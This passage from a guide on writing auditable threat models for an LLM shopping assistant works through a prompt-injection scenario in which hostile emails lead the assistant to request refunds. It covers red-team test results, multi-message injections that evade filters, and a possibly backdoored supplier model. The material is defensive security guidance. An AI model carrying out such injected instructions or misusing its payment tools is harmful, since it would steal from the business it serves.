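A long list of citations may trace back to a single source. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a security company, contributed both attack techniques and a case study about Copilot to ATLAS. A team could cite the technique, the case study and Zenity's own article and appear to have three sources for one experiment. Repetition is also harder to notice when the same attack has different names, and Iyer and colleagues found one attack under 29. Even separate experiments may come from a small group of people. Of the 13 exercises PromptRiskDB lists, five are by one security blog, Embrace the Red. They involved several products and are not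 duplicates, but they are less independent than five results from five laboratories.

An auditor can trace each citation back to whoever ran the test or investigated the incident. Two citations that lead to the same test or investigation count as one piece of evidence.

A cited web page may later change or disappear. *When Online Content Disappears* (Pew Research Center, 2024) found that 38% of pages that existed in 2013 were no longer available ten years later. A changed page can be worse than a dead link because the reader has no warning. ODNI requires agencies to keep a record of any source that may change or vanish, usually for at least a year. People documenting a threat model should keep a copy of each cited page, marked with the date it was saved, for as long as an auditor might need it.

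The last failure is citing a result on a model or product that has since changed. ATLAS includes a 2023 attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, for example. Old results still show that a type of attack is possible, but they are weak evidence about a current product. Old negative results can mislead too, because an attack that failed against an early model may work on a later one that has access to more tools. The citation should give the version tested and the date of the test, and state whether anyone has repeated it since.

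### Citing evidence that must stay confidential

The best evidence that T1 applies to the shop would be a test of the shop's own assistant, but the shop may not want to publish the results. Suppose that on 20 October 2026 a security firm sends 500 hostile emails to a test copy of the assistant, and seven of them produce a refund request. Publishing those seven emails would effectively show readers how to steal from the shop.

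ODNI has a useful rule for this situation. An analyst may leave sensitive details out of a citation but must keep enough for an authorised reader to find the source. The shop's entry could cite:

*Test report RT-1, 20 October 2026, by an outside security firm. 500 emails, seven refund requests. The report lists the versions tested. The head of security holds the full report, and auditors may read it on site.*

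The restricted report should include the emails, the outputs, the settings and the rule for counting a success. The shop can also record a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anybody alters the file. Somebody other than the authors, such as the security firm, must hold the code for it to be useful evidence. The hash then shows that the report hasn't changed since the code was handed over, but not that the test was fair or that it was the only one. A shop that had paid for three tests could cite only the mildest result. An auditor could notice this from a log of every test the shop commissioned, including those that found nothing.

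Confidential incidents are harder to cite because the evidence often belongs to another company. If a fraud manager elsewhere describes a loss by phone, the team should record the date, what the manager saw firsthand and what they only heard about. It should also ask whether the manager would confirm the account to an auditor. If the manager would not, the auditor should treat the incident as an unverified report, however credible it sounds.

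ODNI's practice of removing all sources from public documents is a poor model here, because it leaves outsiders with only the agency's word. A company can usually publish the type of source, its date and who has checked it, without helping an attacker.

### The source field for T1

The team drafted two citations. The first passes and the second fails:

| Part | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Hostile text in an email has made a customer-service assistant misuse its tools | Criminals have already stolen $247,500 through an AI assistant |
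| Source | MITRE ATLAS, version 2026.07, case study AML.CS0037, and the Zenity report it links to | ThreatCluster's summary |
| Passage | The description of the test assistant and of how the researchers extracted customer data | The line "$247,500 stolen" |
| Original source | Zenity, which built the assistant and ran the test | Barracuda, which the draft does not cite |
| Source descriptor | Exercise by a security company on an assistant built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and modelled on one at the consulting firm McKinsey. Microsoft has since fixed the issue, and the prompts no longer work | None |
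| What it does not show | That a criminal has done this, that it works on the shop's model, or that it can produce a refund | Left blank |
| Saved copy | 16 October 2026 | None |
| Checked by | The engineer responsible for P1, who read both documents | Nobody |

Replacing ThreatCluster with Barracuda would not have fixed the second citation, because Barracuda's testers stole no money from a victim and used the assistant from inside an account they already controlled. In T1, the attacker has no account and has to deceive the assistant from outside. The team deleted the claim and wrote instead: "No confirmed theft found in the ATLAS case studies, version 2026.07. No other incident database searched."

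For the claim that T1 applies to the shop, the field cites P2's code, which the engineer read on 14 October, and test report RT-1. The code shows that P2 pays without an employee's approval, and the test shows that an email can trigger the request. Seven of the 500 attempts succeeded, a rate of 1.4% for those emails. The likelihood of an attack also depends on how many people try and how good their emails are. The team has no source for that, so the field records the likelihood as the team's own judgement, with low confidence.

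## How should assumptions be written so that they can be checked?

W3C defines an assumption as a condition that people believe to be true and that has to be true for the threat model to hold. A fact from the code becomes an assumption as soon as the team relies on it staying true. The engineer who read P2's code on 14 October could cite it for what the refund service did that day, but T1 depends on what P2 will do next month, which nobody can cite a source for.

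Assumptions can remove a threat from the list, add one or change its priority. The shop's threat model contains all three kinds:

| Label | Assumption | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | P1 sends the model only the text of an email | Removes the threat of instructions hidden in an attached image |
| A2 | P1 copies only the order number, amount and date from the order database | Removes the threat of instructions in a delivery note |
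| A3 | P2 never refunds more than $100 on one order | Lowers the priority of T1 |
| A4 | Anyone can email the support address as often as they like | Adds T1, because any stranger can attempt it |

W3C keeps assumptions separate from decisions about scope. An auditor can check an assumption because it can be false, whereas a decision such as leaving the card network out of the diagram may be unwise but can't be false.

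### What people write without guidance

*A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) covers 640 assumptions from 96 threat models of the same system, an online service that produces and delivers documents such as invoices and payslips. Master's students wrote 91 of the models and experts wrote five. Everyone worked on paper from the same data flow diagram and had two and a half hours to find threats and list their assumptions on a separate sheet. Two experts then classified the assumptions independently and resolved their disagreements.

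| | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of assumptions | 602 | 38 |
| Removed threats | 58% | 74% |
| Added threats | 24% | 18% |
| Changed a threat's priority | 16% | 3% |
| Effect unclear | 2% | 5% |
| Gave a condition but not its effect on the threat model | 70% | 58% |

"Passwords are encrypted" is a typical assumption. It gives a condition, but a reader has to work out which threats the author left out because of it. Van Landuyt and Joosen could usually do this from the rest of the threat model, but they failed for 14 assumptions, including one that two components communicate through sockets, a common way for programs to exchange data.

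Assumptions that remove threats need the most care, because a reader may find no other sign that those threats were considered. If an author assumes that encryption keys are stored safely and an engineer later finds them in a shared folder, someone has to reconsider every threat the assumption removed. That is only practical if the author listed those threats. Van Landuyt and Joosen therefore want authors to record the assumed condition and its effect, with references to the excluded threats. They suggest keeping other kinds of assumption inside the entries those assumptions affect.

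About 40% of the assumptions were that some security measure was in place. Only about 9% mentioned the attacker, even indirectly, and about 12% mentioned trust in an outside party. Of the 91 students, 23 wrote at least one assumption that the researchers rejected as implausible. One example was that delivery reports contain nothing useful to an attacker, when they actually reveal who has received or read a document.

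The expert percentages come from only five people, so one person's habits could have shifted them noticeably. Van Landuyt and Joosen acknowledge that the time limit may also have encouraged people to rule threats out. They told participants to ignore denial of service and elevation of privilege, so the study has no assumptions about threats of T1's type. But they report largely similar results from their 2019 study, *A descriptive study of assumptions made in LINDDUN privacy threat elicitation*, which used a smart-metering system. Anyone who doubts the classification can repeat it with the student and expert data, which can be downloaded from *The role of assumptions in STRIDE threat modeling* (2024), a page on Van Landuyt's website.

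### The assumption record

Adam Shostack's template for recording assumptions, as Van Landuyt and Joosen describe it, includes the impact if the assumption is wrong, whom to talk to about it, and who is following up. Shostack also advises teams to keep checking assumptions as development continues and to track those checks alongside their other open issues. The template leaves the wording to the author, and many of the student assumptions were poorly worded.

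*CauSec* (2026), a study of tools that search code for security flaws, uses a stricter form:

*assumption = (precondition, condition, outcome)*

The precondition is optional. Each assumption has only one outcome, so a developer's claim that a new method is faster without losing accuracy or precision becomes three assumptions. Each needs its own test, since the method could easily be faster but less precise. Likewise, the shop should split "the cap protects us from hostile emails and a dishonest supplier" into two assumptions.

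A1 also needs more exact wording. It is unclear whether "the text of an email" includes the subject line and the names of attached files, and an attacker can write instructions in either. The engineer who wrote P1 may not notice the ambiguity. *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (2025), a study of machine-learning practitioners, found that developers and data scientists usually write assumptions in terms of inputs and outputs, and are less likely to appreciate their wider implications. Someone in another role should read each assumption before the team relies on it.

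*Assumption-Driven Design* (Loscocco, Gregory and Meushaw, 2018), from the US National Security Agency, has designers record low, medium or high confidence in each assumption, because a team may not know whether an assumption is true. Designers also record the minimum confidence they require, and the design is unfinished while any assumption is below its minimum. *TRACE* (2026), a threat modelling method, labels anything in the system description that has no source as an "inferred assumption". A senior reviewer must approve the description before the team starts looking for threats, so that a guess on the diagram isn't later mistaken for a fact.

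Here is the full record for A1:

| Part | What to record | For A1 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | One statement that is either true or false | P1 sends the model the subject and body text of an email, and nothing from attachments, including their file names |
| Effect | Whether it removes a threat, adds one or changes its priority | Removes the threat of instructions hidden in an attached image |
| What depends on it | Entries, rejected threats and evidence | The rejected image threat. Test report RT-1, which covers only text |
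| Evidence | The source, with a date | P1's code, which the engineer responsible for P2 read on 21 October 2026 |
| Confidence | The present level and the minimum | High. The minimum is also high |
| Impact if wrong | What could then happen | An attacker could put instructions where a check of the text would miss them |
| Whom to ask | The person who knows the facts | The engineer responsible for P1 |
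| Owner | The person who follows up | The head of security |
| Test | How to find out whether it is false | Send an email with an attached image. Put one code word in the image and another in its file name. The saved prompt must contain neither the image nor either word |
| Expiry | When the team must check again | 21 January 2027, or any earlier change to the code that builds the prompt |

The engineer responsible for P1 knows the most about A1 but is also the most likely to break it while adding a feature, so the record names someone else as A1's owner.

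The test is an attempt to prove A1 false. *Future-Back Threat Modeling* (2025) takes the same approach, in which the team turns each assumption into a testable statement, then challenges it with simulated attacks and other evidence before deciding how to respond.

Filling in ten rows for every assumption would be too much work. Loscocco and colleagues warn that tracking every assumption without software can be burdensome, and advise concentrating on those most relevant to security. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, likewise aims to make critical assumptions visible without recording every background belief. A workable rule is to write the full record only when an entry would change if the assumption were false.

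### What access does the attacker have?

Research papers often assume the attacker has more access than an outsider normally would. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared the assumptions behind six well-studied types of attack with survey answers from 271 people who work with AI in industry.

| What the attacker needs | Common assumption in research | What practitioners reported |
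|---|---|---|
| To alter training data | Most papers on corrupting a model's training data alter 10–30% of it | 72% gave outsiders no access to the data, and 7% made it public |
| To see the model's internals | Some attacks that trick a model into a wrong answer need this | 76% gave no access to the model, and 8% made it public |
| To send inputs to the model | Most papers on doing this without seeing the internals need 100 to 1,000 attempts | 37% allowed no attempts, 16% fewer than 100, 5% between 100 and 1,000, and 16% an unlimited number |

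All six types of attack were possible against some of the systems. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often overestimates what attackers can do, but they don't conclude that companies can ignore it. Attackers also don't always need direct access. Some companies kept their training data closed but had taken much of it from public sources, where an attacker could tamper with it first. Nearly half of the respondents adapted models made by someone else.

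These percentages would be a poor basis for the shop's assumptions. Grosse and colleagues collected answers between April and July 2023 and did not send the survey to people who said they worked only with services such as ChatGPT, so the survey would probably have excluded the shop's engineers, who call a supplier's model. The respondents also described their own systems, and about three-quarters of their companies had headquarters in Europe or North America.

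The shop can describe an attacker's access from its own diagram. A stranger can send any number of emails and read the replies, but cannot see the assistant's instructions. The number of attempts matters a great deal. In test RT-1, 1.4% of the hostile emails produced a refund request. If each new email had the same chance, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 50 emails would be:

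*1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 51%*

With 100 emails, it would be about 76%. A patient attacker could do better by learning from the replies. The shop might limit each address to five emails a day, but one person can use many addresses. Grosse and colleagues also advise against basing a security assessment on settings that somebody can easily change.

Experts disagree on how much to assume about attackers. Van Landuyt and Joosen want threat models to include explicit profiles of attackers and their capabilities. W3C leaves attackers out of its example diagram and warns that assuming limits on them can expose a system to unforeseen attacks. These positions are compatible if the team describes the access its system gives and avoids guessing at skill or motive. An auditor can test the assumption "A stranger cannot edit the assistant's instructions", but would find it much harder to check a STRIDE study participant's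 assumption that there was "no point" in an attacker tampering with registration data.

### Suppliers, filters, evaluations and reviewers

One assumption in the STRIDE study was that outside companies had signed service agreements and would "behave accordingly". The threat model depends on whether suppliers keep their agreements, which a signed contract doesn't show. If the shop assumes that its supplier will give notice before changing the LLM, it can send the same 50 test emails every week and compare the results. A sudden difference would be a reason to ask the supplier, although a small one could be chance because LLM outputs vary.

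"The filter stops prompt injection" is too broad to be true of any known filter. "The filter blocks at least 95% of the emails in RT-1" can be tested, but it doesn't show whether the filter blocks the emails that work on the model. Seven of the 500 emails in RT-1 (1.4%) produced a refund request. Multiplying that 1.4% by the 5% that get past the filter gives a success rate of only 0.07% for hostile emails, but this is valid only if the two failures are unrelated. They may be related, because a politely worded email might well get past both the filter and the model. If the 25 emails that the filter missed included all seven, it would have prevented none of the refund requests. The shop should therefore run those seven emails through the filter before relying on it.

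**Evaluations.** A developer may leave a scenario out of a frontier threat model because its model failed the relevant tests. This assumes that the testers found everything the model could do, and that an attacker with more time or better tools would not get further. The developer should record the tools, the number of attempts and any extra training the testers used, and set an expiry date for the assumption, because people may find better ways to use the same model. The choice of tests is also an assumption. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that traditional risk assessment, developed largely for nuclear power and aerospace, relies on engineers being able to specify in advance how a system might fail, which makes it a poor fit for LLMs in open-ended settings.

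**Human review.** Another assumption in the STRIDE study was that all employees had strong passwords because they had received password training. Someone writing an AI threat model can make the same mistake by assuming that a reviewer will catch the AI's errors. If the shop required employees to approve refunds, it could test this assumption by adding some false requests to the queue and counting how many the employees approved. It should also record what the employees see, because an employee who reads only the AI's summary of an email may be reading text that the attacker influenced.

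### When one team's assumption is another team's duty

Brook Schoenfield, a security specialist, describes working with teams at Intel that thought their threat modeling was complete once they had a model for each component. In *Threat Models in SBOMs*, a forum discussion that stephendv started, Schoenfield objects that "threat models are not additive". Two components can each work as designed and still create a weakness when connected.

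Schoenfield proposes that each component come with a "security contract" that lists what it protects against and what it leaves to others. In the example, a gateway checks the format of incoming messages but not their content. Any component that receives those messages must check the content itself. If its developers assume that the gateway has already done so, the content goes unchecked.

T1 arises in much the same way. P2 pays any request from P1 within the cap, on the assumption that P1 sends only legitimate ones, but P1 passes on whatever the model requests. An engineer who examined P2 alone might find it sound, and would be right as long as that assumption held.

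The shop and its supplier could make the same mistake if each relies on the other to deal with prompt injection. For example, the supplier might assume in its threat model that customers will check the model's output before acting on it, while the shop assumes in its own that the supplier has trained the model to ignore instructions in emails. The shop should look through the supplier's documentation for assumptions about customers and record each one in its own threat model as a duty, with a response and an owner. The supplier has no duty to meet the shop's assumptions unless it has agreed to them. The shop can ask for a written commitment, and should record any refusal as a reason for low confidence in the assumption.

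Starting with the whole system makes these gaps easier to find. *Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2014) describes how Microsoft ended up with many separate threat models in the mid-2000s. Microsoft required one for every new feature, each feature had its own team, and modeling the whole product was rarely anyone's priority. Shostack found that these separate models are very hard to combine and recommends starting from the highest-level view available. A shop that buys its AI model from a supplier can't see the whole system, so it depends more on the supplier to state its assumptions.

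### Making A1 false

Loscocco and colleagues show how to trace a failed assumption through an office network that uses only cables. Its designers consider the risk acceptable because of eight assumptions, including that outsiders cannot reach the company's servers and that only company computers can see the traffic. The company then adds wireless access. Outsiders nearby can now intercept traffic and perhaps send their own, so both assumptions fail. The designers might respond with encryption, which adds new assumptions about how people use it.

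The same reasoning undermines a third assumption on their list, that all traffic comes from inside the company, but they don't mention this. Even careful people can miss a consequence when they trace assumptions by hand.

*Accountable partial understanding* recommends testing whether an organisation's tracking of assumptions still works when something changes. A team can do this on paper by declaring one assumption false and tracing the consequences. For example, if the shop lets customers send photos of damaged goods and P1 passes the photos to the model, A1 becomes false.

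| Part of the threat model | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in an attached image, previously rejected | Becomes a new entry, T2 | Only A1 kept it off the list |
| T1 | Stays, but needs a new test | RT-1 tested the old version of P1. The new one may also change how the model responds to text |
| Information disclosure through F4 | The team looks at it again | A photo may show a face or an address label, and the shop now sends it to the supplier |
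| Denial of service through F4 | The team looks at it again | A flood of large photos could overload the connection or run up the supplier's bill |
| Instructions in a delivery note, previously rejected | No change | This depends on A2 |
| A model secretly trained to approve refunds, previously rejected | No change | The team relied on the cap, which is A3 |
| The refund cap | No change | P2 applies it however the request came about |

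The team could have found the first two rows directly from A1's record, because it lists the image threat and RT-1. The record does not list the two threats to F4, so the team would find those only by returning to the diagram and applying STRIDE again to each flow that now carries photos. The team should then add them to the record.

T1, T2 and the rejected threat from the supplier now all depend on A3. The head of security should therefore test A3 first by sending P2 two separate $100 refund requests for the same order. If P2 compares each request with the cap without counting earlier refunds, it will pay both.

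## How can the record say what it may have missed?

The head of security can test A3 because somebody wrote it down. A missing threat leaves nothing to test, and an auditor who reads only the entries cannot see the gap. Gaps arise in four ways:

- The team left something out on purpose, as the shop did with the card network.
- The method has a known weakness. STRIDE, for example, has no category for physical harm.
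- The threat is in the record, but its likelihood or severity may be wrong.
- Nobody thought of the threat. The team cannot list such threats, but it can try to estimate how many there are.

A stock disclaimer such as "This threat model may not identify every threat" is true of any threat model, so an auditor can do nothing with it. The shop could write this instead:

*Test report RT-1 used single emails. An attacker who spreads instructions over several messages may succeed more often than 1.4% of the time. This affects the likelihood and expected loss of T1. A test with conversations of up to five messages would remove the limitation.*

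An auditor can confirm the first sentence against the report, look for other entries that rely on RT-1, and check later whether the new test took place. The shop also gets a task it can schedule and price.

### A published list of exclusions

PHANTOM-B, the set of eight prompts for teams that call an LLM, comes with a list of what it leaves out by design. Shostack excludes threats to teams that train models, and leaves out defences because they change faster than the threats. The prompts focus on practical threats rather than coverage of the academic literature, and they are not meant to be the authoritative source on any threat.

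The stated exclusion of training is useful because readers can tell at once whether it matters to them. The stated preference for practical threats is much less useful because the paper does not list what it removed. For example, none of the eight prompts covers an attack that copies a model by sending it many questions, and readers have to guess why.

One of PHANTOM-B's prompts, "missing security engineering", is a catch-all for ordinary security problems. Dandy explains in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption* that engineers who worked through longer catalogues kept finding threats they already had from STRIDE, so PHANTOM-B leaves out anything that standard threat modelling should catch. This makes it quick to use, but a team also needs to apply another method to the whole system. For example, STRIDE's denial-of-service category covers an email that runs up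 the supplier's bill, but a team using PHANTOM-B alone would have only the catch-all to remind it of that threat.

The list also doesn't show how many relevant threats people miss when they use the prompts. Shostack + Associates' *A busy Black Hat* calls PHANTOM-B "practical and validated", but the white paper reports no test of it. A team that relies on PHANTOM-B should record this as a weakness of its method.

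### Three techniques on one system

Testing several techniques on the same system can show where each one is weak. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, did this with a small company's system that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports. They searched the literature in June 2025, narrowed 337 papers to eight, and chose three techniques designed for generative AI:

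- AIaaS applies STRIDE to groups of assets, such as data and models.
- ADMIn works through attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI is a software tool that adds AI components to the diagram and draws on catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS.

The researchers applied each technique to four processes supported by generative AI and to the data flowing in and out of them. They then matched the results to the 2025 edition of OWASP's list.

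| OWASP category | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Nothing | All four processes | All four processes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | All four processes | Three outgoing flows | All four processes, three outgoing flows |
| Data and model poisoning | All four processes, five incoming flows | All four processes, five incoming flows | Five incoming and three outgoing flows |
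| Unbounded consumption (overuse of the model) | Two processes | Two processes | Two processes |
| Supply chain, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage, misinformation | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The tenth category, which concerns the databases some LLM products search, did not apply. No technique found anything in five of the other nine. Two of those five, improper output handling and excessive agency, matter a great deal for T1. The first means passing a model's output to other software without checking it, as P1 does, and the second covers the assistant's power to pay. AIaaS also missed prompt injection, so a team that used it alone might never have reached T1.

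The comparison covered only one system, and the researchers left out doubtful matches, which may have lowered the counts. They also measured the techniques against OWASP's list, so the comparison cannot reveal threats that the list lacks. Seven of the company's developers rated ThreatFinderAI highest, but they judged the techniques from a written report without using them. Even so, a team that has used one of these techniques could copy the empty categories into its limitations and search them by another method.

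### Measuring coverage

A team cannot calculate what share of all threats its threat model covers, because nobody has a complete list of threats. Adamov and colleagues point out that the number of valid threats has no theoretical upper limit. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes a similar point about logs of AI agents' actions. An auditor can calculate the share of events that reached the log only by comparing the log with a list of expected events, and even a perfect score does not prove that the log is complete. A team can still measure coverage of a narrower set, provided it states what that set is.

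The simplest measure of coverage is the share of pairs of diagram elements and STRIDE types that the team went through. The shop's team went through all 40 pairs, so its coverage of the diagram is 100%. But the diagram omits the employees who write the assistant's instructions, so none of the 40 pairs concerns them.

The team can also compare the entries with a catalogue it did not use to find them. The shop's team used OWASP's list, so matching T1 to that list again would prove little. Comparing the entries with PHANTOM-B would reveal the limitation of RT-1, because the PHANTOM-B paper describes prompt injections that attackers spread over several messages to get past filters.

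Measured coverage depends heavily on what counts as a match. *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (2026) compared a generated threat model with a hidden reference list of 11 threats. The generated model covered five threats well and six partly, so its coverage was 45% counting only good matches, 73% counting partial matches as half, and 100% counting any match. *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (2026), which is about company security policies, warns that treating partial coverage as full creates false assurance, because a reviewer may conclude that no more work is needed. A team should give the strict figure and state its matching rule.

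### Comparing two teams

Both measures depend on an existing list. A third approach, capture-recapture, uses the overlap between two independent searches to estimate how much both missed. It comes from ecology, where researchers catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second group. If half of the marked animals turn up in the second group, that group probably contains about half of the population.

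*estimated total = (found by team A × found by team B) ÷ found by both*

Suppose team A finds 30 threats, team B finds 25, and 15 are on both lists. Team B found half of team A's threats. If it also found half of all threats, there are 50 in total (30 × 25 ÷ 15). Together the teams found 40 different threats (30 + 25 − 15), so they missed about 10.

*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) uses Chapman's corrected formula, which adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result. The formula gives an estimate of 49 threats. The uncertainty is large, and Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, recommend reporting a range. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 39 to 60 threats. The teams have found 40, so they may have missed anywhere from none to about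 20.

The estimate also depends on the matching rule. If a lenient judge matched 20 threats across the two lists, the estimate would fall to about 38 threats, with two or three missed. A strict judge who accepted only 10 matches would estimate 75 threats, with 30 missed. False threats can also inflate the estimate, because a threat that one team invented is unlikely to appear on the other team's list. Somebody should remove these before counting.

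### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula assumes that the teams search independently and that every threat is equally easy to find. Teams that use the same checklist break both assumptions. Suppose a system faces 50 threats, but the checklist covers only 25. Each team finds 20 threats, all from the checklist, and the teams have 16 in common. The formula gives 20 × 20 ÷ 16, or 25, which is the number of threats on the checklist. Together the teams have found 24 threats, so they would conclude that they missed one, when they missed 26.

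Independent teams can also miss the same failure. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two hospital teams that separately listed what could go wrong with two antibiotics. Neither team included missed doses, although these were the most common failure in the hospitals' incident reports. Checking the lists against those reports revealed the omission, which comparing the lists with each other would not have done.

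Two teams that rely on LLMs may be even less independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models share more errors when they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. Forecasting differs from threat modelling, but the record should still list the models each team used.

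In software inspection, several people read a document to find defects. Capture-recapture was introduced there in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004). *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested the method on specifications that had a known number of defects and had been inspected by professionals at NASA. Most estimates of the number of defects were too low. No version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With three, even the best version had a typical error of more than 27%. With at least four, the typical error was 5% to 16% for versions that allowed some defects to be harder to find than others.

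Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report underestimates in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, and propose a correction based on experience. A threat modelling team could make a similar correction only if it had counted the threats discovered after its earlier threat models. Without that history, the two-team example is best read as "probably at least 10 missed". The teams can improve the estimate by using different methods and catalogues and by not talking to each other until both lists are final.

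### How certain are the ratings?

A listed threat may still have the wrong priority. The hospital teams used failure mode and effects analysis, in which people score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. Shebl and colleagues consider the multiplication invalid because the scores only put failures in order. A severity of 8 is worse than 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Scores of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, and so do 8, 3 and 8, but adding one point to severity raises the first total by 64 and the second by only 24.

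Multiplying a likelihood score by a severity score has the same fault, unlike multiplying a probability by an amount of money. The result of the second calculation is still only as accurate as its two estimates.

The hospital teams expected most failures to happen at least once a month. Staff who had reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams may have exaggerated, or staff may have judged the risk from the few incidents that anyone reported. A record with only the teams' scores would not show this disagreement.

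Agreement within a team can also hide earlier disagreement. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a British centre, individual scores for 17 of 34 failures differed by more than five points on at least one ten-point scale. The team then met and agreed on single scores. The record should keep the original scores, as it should keep the original expert estimates.

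### The risk that remains

For T1, the shop can replace a severity score with a calculation of residual risk. Suppose the finance team compares refunds with returned goods every Monday, so false refunds could continue for a week. If an attacker sent 1,000 emails in that time and 1.4% succeeded at $100 each, the loss would be $1,400. If the attacker learned from the replies and reached a success rate of 10%, the loss would be $10,000. Both figures depend on the invented number of emails, so the shop should record them as scenarios rather than forecasts.

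If A3 holds, the attacker needs 14 orders for 14 payments of $100, but otherwise one order may be enough.

Somebody with authority over the money then has to accept the residual risk. The entry might read, "On 26 October 2026, the head of finance accepted a loss of up to $10,000 a week from T1." That amount covers only T1. Adding up the residual risk of every entry would understate the shop's total risk, because the sum leaves out threats that the team failed to find.

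### Would a list of gaps help attackers or create liability?

In *Publish Your Threat Models!*, Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) respond to the objection that a public threat model helps attackers. They argue that if it does, the product probably has a real flaw that its maker should fix, and that determined attackers find their own way in anyway. They would remove employees' names and trade secrets but keep all relevant threats, partly because an obvious omission can itself give attackers a clue.

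Their advice to fix the flaw works less well for T1, because prompt injection has no complete fix. A public note that RT-1 used only single emails would give a thief an obvious place to start.

Lawyers worry that a security assessment could later be used against their client in court. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) drew on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. Most of the lawyers said it was difficult to keep assessments written before an attack out of a later lawsuit. Several tried to prevent assessments that made a client look bad, and one told the assessors to leave an alarming report as a draft. Yet most interviewees thought fear of lawsuits deterred companies from assessing their security more in theory than in practice, because the benefits of better security far outweighed the risk.

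Claiming to have no gaps carries a legal risk. Kohnfelder and Shostack suggest that American regulators might treat a bare statement that a company has "fully mitigated" every threat as deceptive. They also cite the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which from late 2027 will require makers of many digital products to tell users about known or foreseeable circumstances that could lead to significant security risks.

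These objections are good reasons to limit who sees the list, but not to skip writing it. An auditor needs the full list, which the shop can show on site along with RT-1. The public version could mention that the diagram omits the card network but leave out the gap in the email test. Calm, factual wording also helps, because some of the lawyers complained that assessors exaggerated problems to sell more work. Each limitation should have an owner and a date. If the date passes and the shop has neither acted nor explained the delay, the list becomes evidence that it knew about the problem and did nothing.

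### The limitations field for T1

| Kind | Limitation | What it affects | What would remove it | Owner and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate exclusion | The diagram omits the employees who write the assistant's instructions | T1 covers only hostile text from emails. An employee could also cause false refunds | Add the employees to the diagram and apply STRIDE again | Head of security, 15 January 2027 |
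| Weakness of the method | The team did not consult OWASP's list for AI agents, and nobody from customer support took part | The search for threats close to T1, especially those involving P2's power to pay | Go through the list with a customer-support employee | Engineer responsible for P2, 15 January 2027 |
| Weakness of the evidence | RT-1 used single emails | The 1.4% success rate and the expected loss | Test conversations of up to five messages | Head of security, 31 January 2027 |
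| Weakness of the evidence | Nobody has tested whether P2 counts earlier refunds (A3) | The number of orders an attacker needs | Send P2 two $100 requests for the same order | Head of security, 11 December 2026 |
| Uncertain rating | The shop has no data on how many people attempt T1 | The likelihood of T1 and its residual risk | Count hostile emails for three months. This would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it | Engineer responsible for P1, 31 March 2027 |
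| Threats nobody thought of | Only one team searched, and it has no estimate of what it missed | The whole threat model | Nothing would remove this. A second team using another method could reduce it | Head of security, 30 June 2027 |

The last limitation applies to every entry, so the shop can record it once for the whole threat model and refer to it from T1.

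## How are authorship, scope and versions recorded, and when must the record be revised?

Some facts apply to every entry in a threat model, such as who wrote it and which version of the system it describes, so the shop can record them once, at the front. An auditor should read them first, because even a careful entry may no longer be true if the shop has since rebuilt the assistant it describes.

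### Who wrote it and who approved it

The internal record needs to name authors because the person in a role can change. "The engineer responsible for P1" may be a different person by March, and then an auditor cannot tell whom to ask about a decision from October. A public version can list roles instead.

The record should also state each author's competence and interests. "Has maintained P2 for three years, no training in LLM security" is more useful to an auditor than "senior engineer". Interests are easy to overlook because they are usually not improper. The engineer responsible for P2 had a reason to prefer the cap, because they would have had to build the approval step if the team had decided that an employee must approve every refund. A consultant whose firm sells security tests has a reason to find more threats. Both should contribute to the threat model, but readers should know about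 their interests.

A reviewer checks whether the content is right, and an approver has the authority to put the document into force. In a small company, one person may do both jobs or may review an entry they helped to write, and the company should note this in the record.

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, want approvals and waivers (permissions to depart from a rule) stored with the technical facts, along with their reasons and scope, instead of in email threads. The shop has already granted an unrecorded waiver by letting the assistant pay refunds although nobody has tested A3, the assumption about the refund cap. The record should name whoever allowed this.

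### Which system it covers

Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the problem of scope with a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the customer complains months later, the bank needs to know which model version the chatbot was using when it made the recommendation, which instructions and settings were active, and who had approved them. In many companies, these facts are scattered across configuration files, software logs and emails. The researchers propose giving instructions, search indexes, tool definitions and safety policies their own versions, because a change to any of them can alter what the system does.

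The model's name needs particular care because suppliers often offer both a dated release, which stays the same, and a general name that always points to the newest release. If P1 asks for the general name, the model can change without any change to the shop's code, and a threat model that records only that name does not show which release it covers.

The first approved version of the shop's threat model could begin like this:

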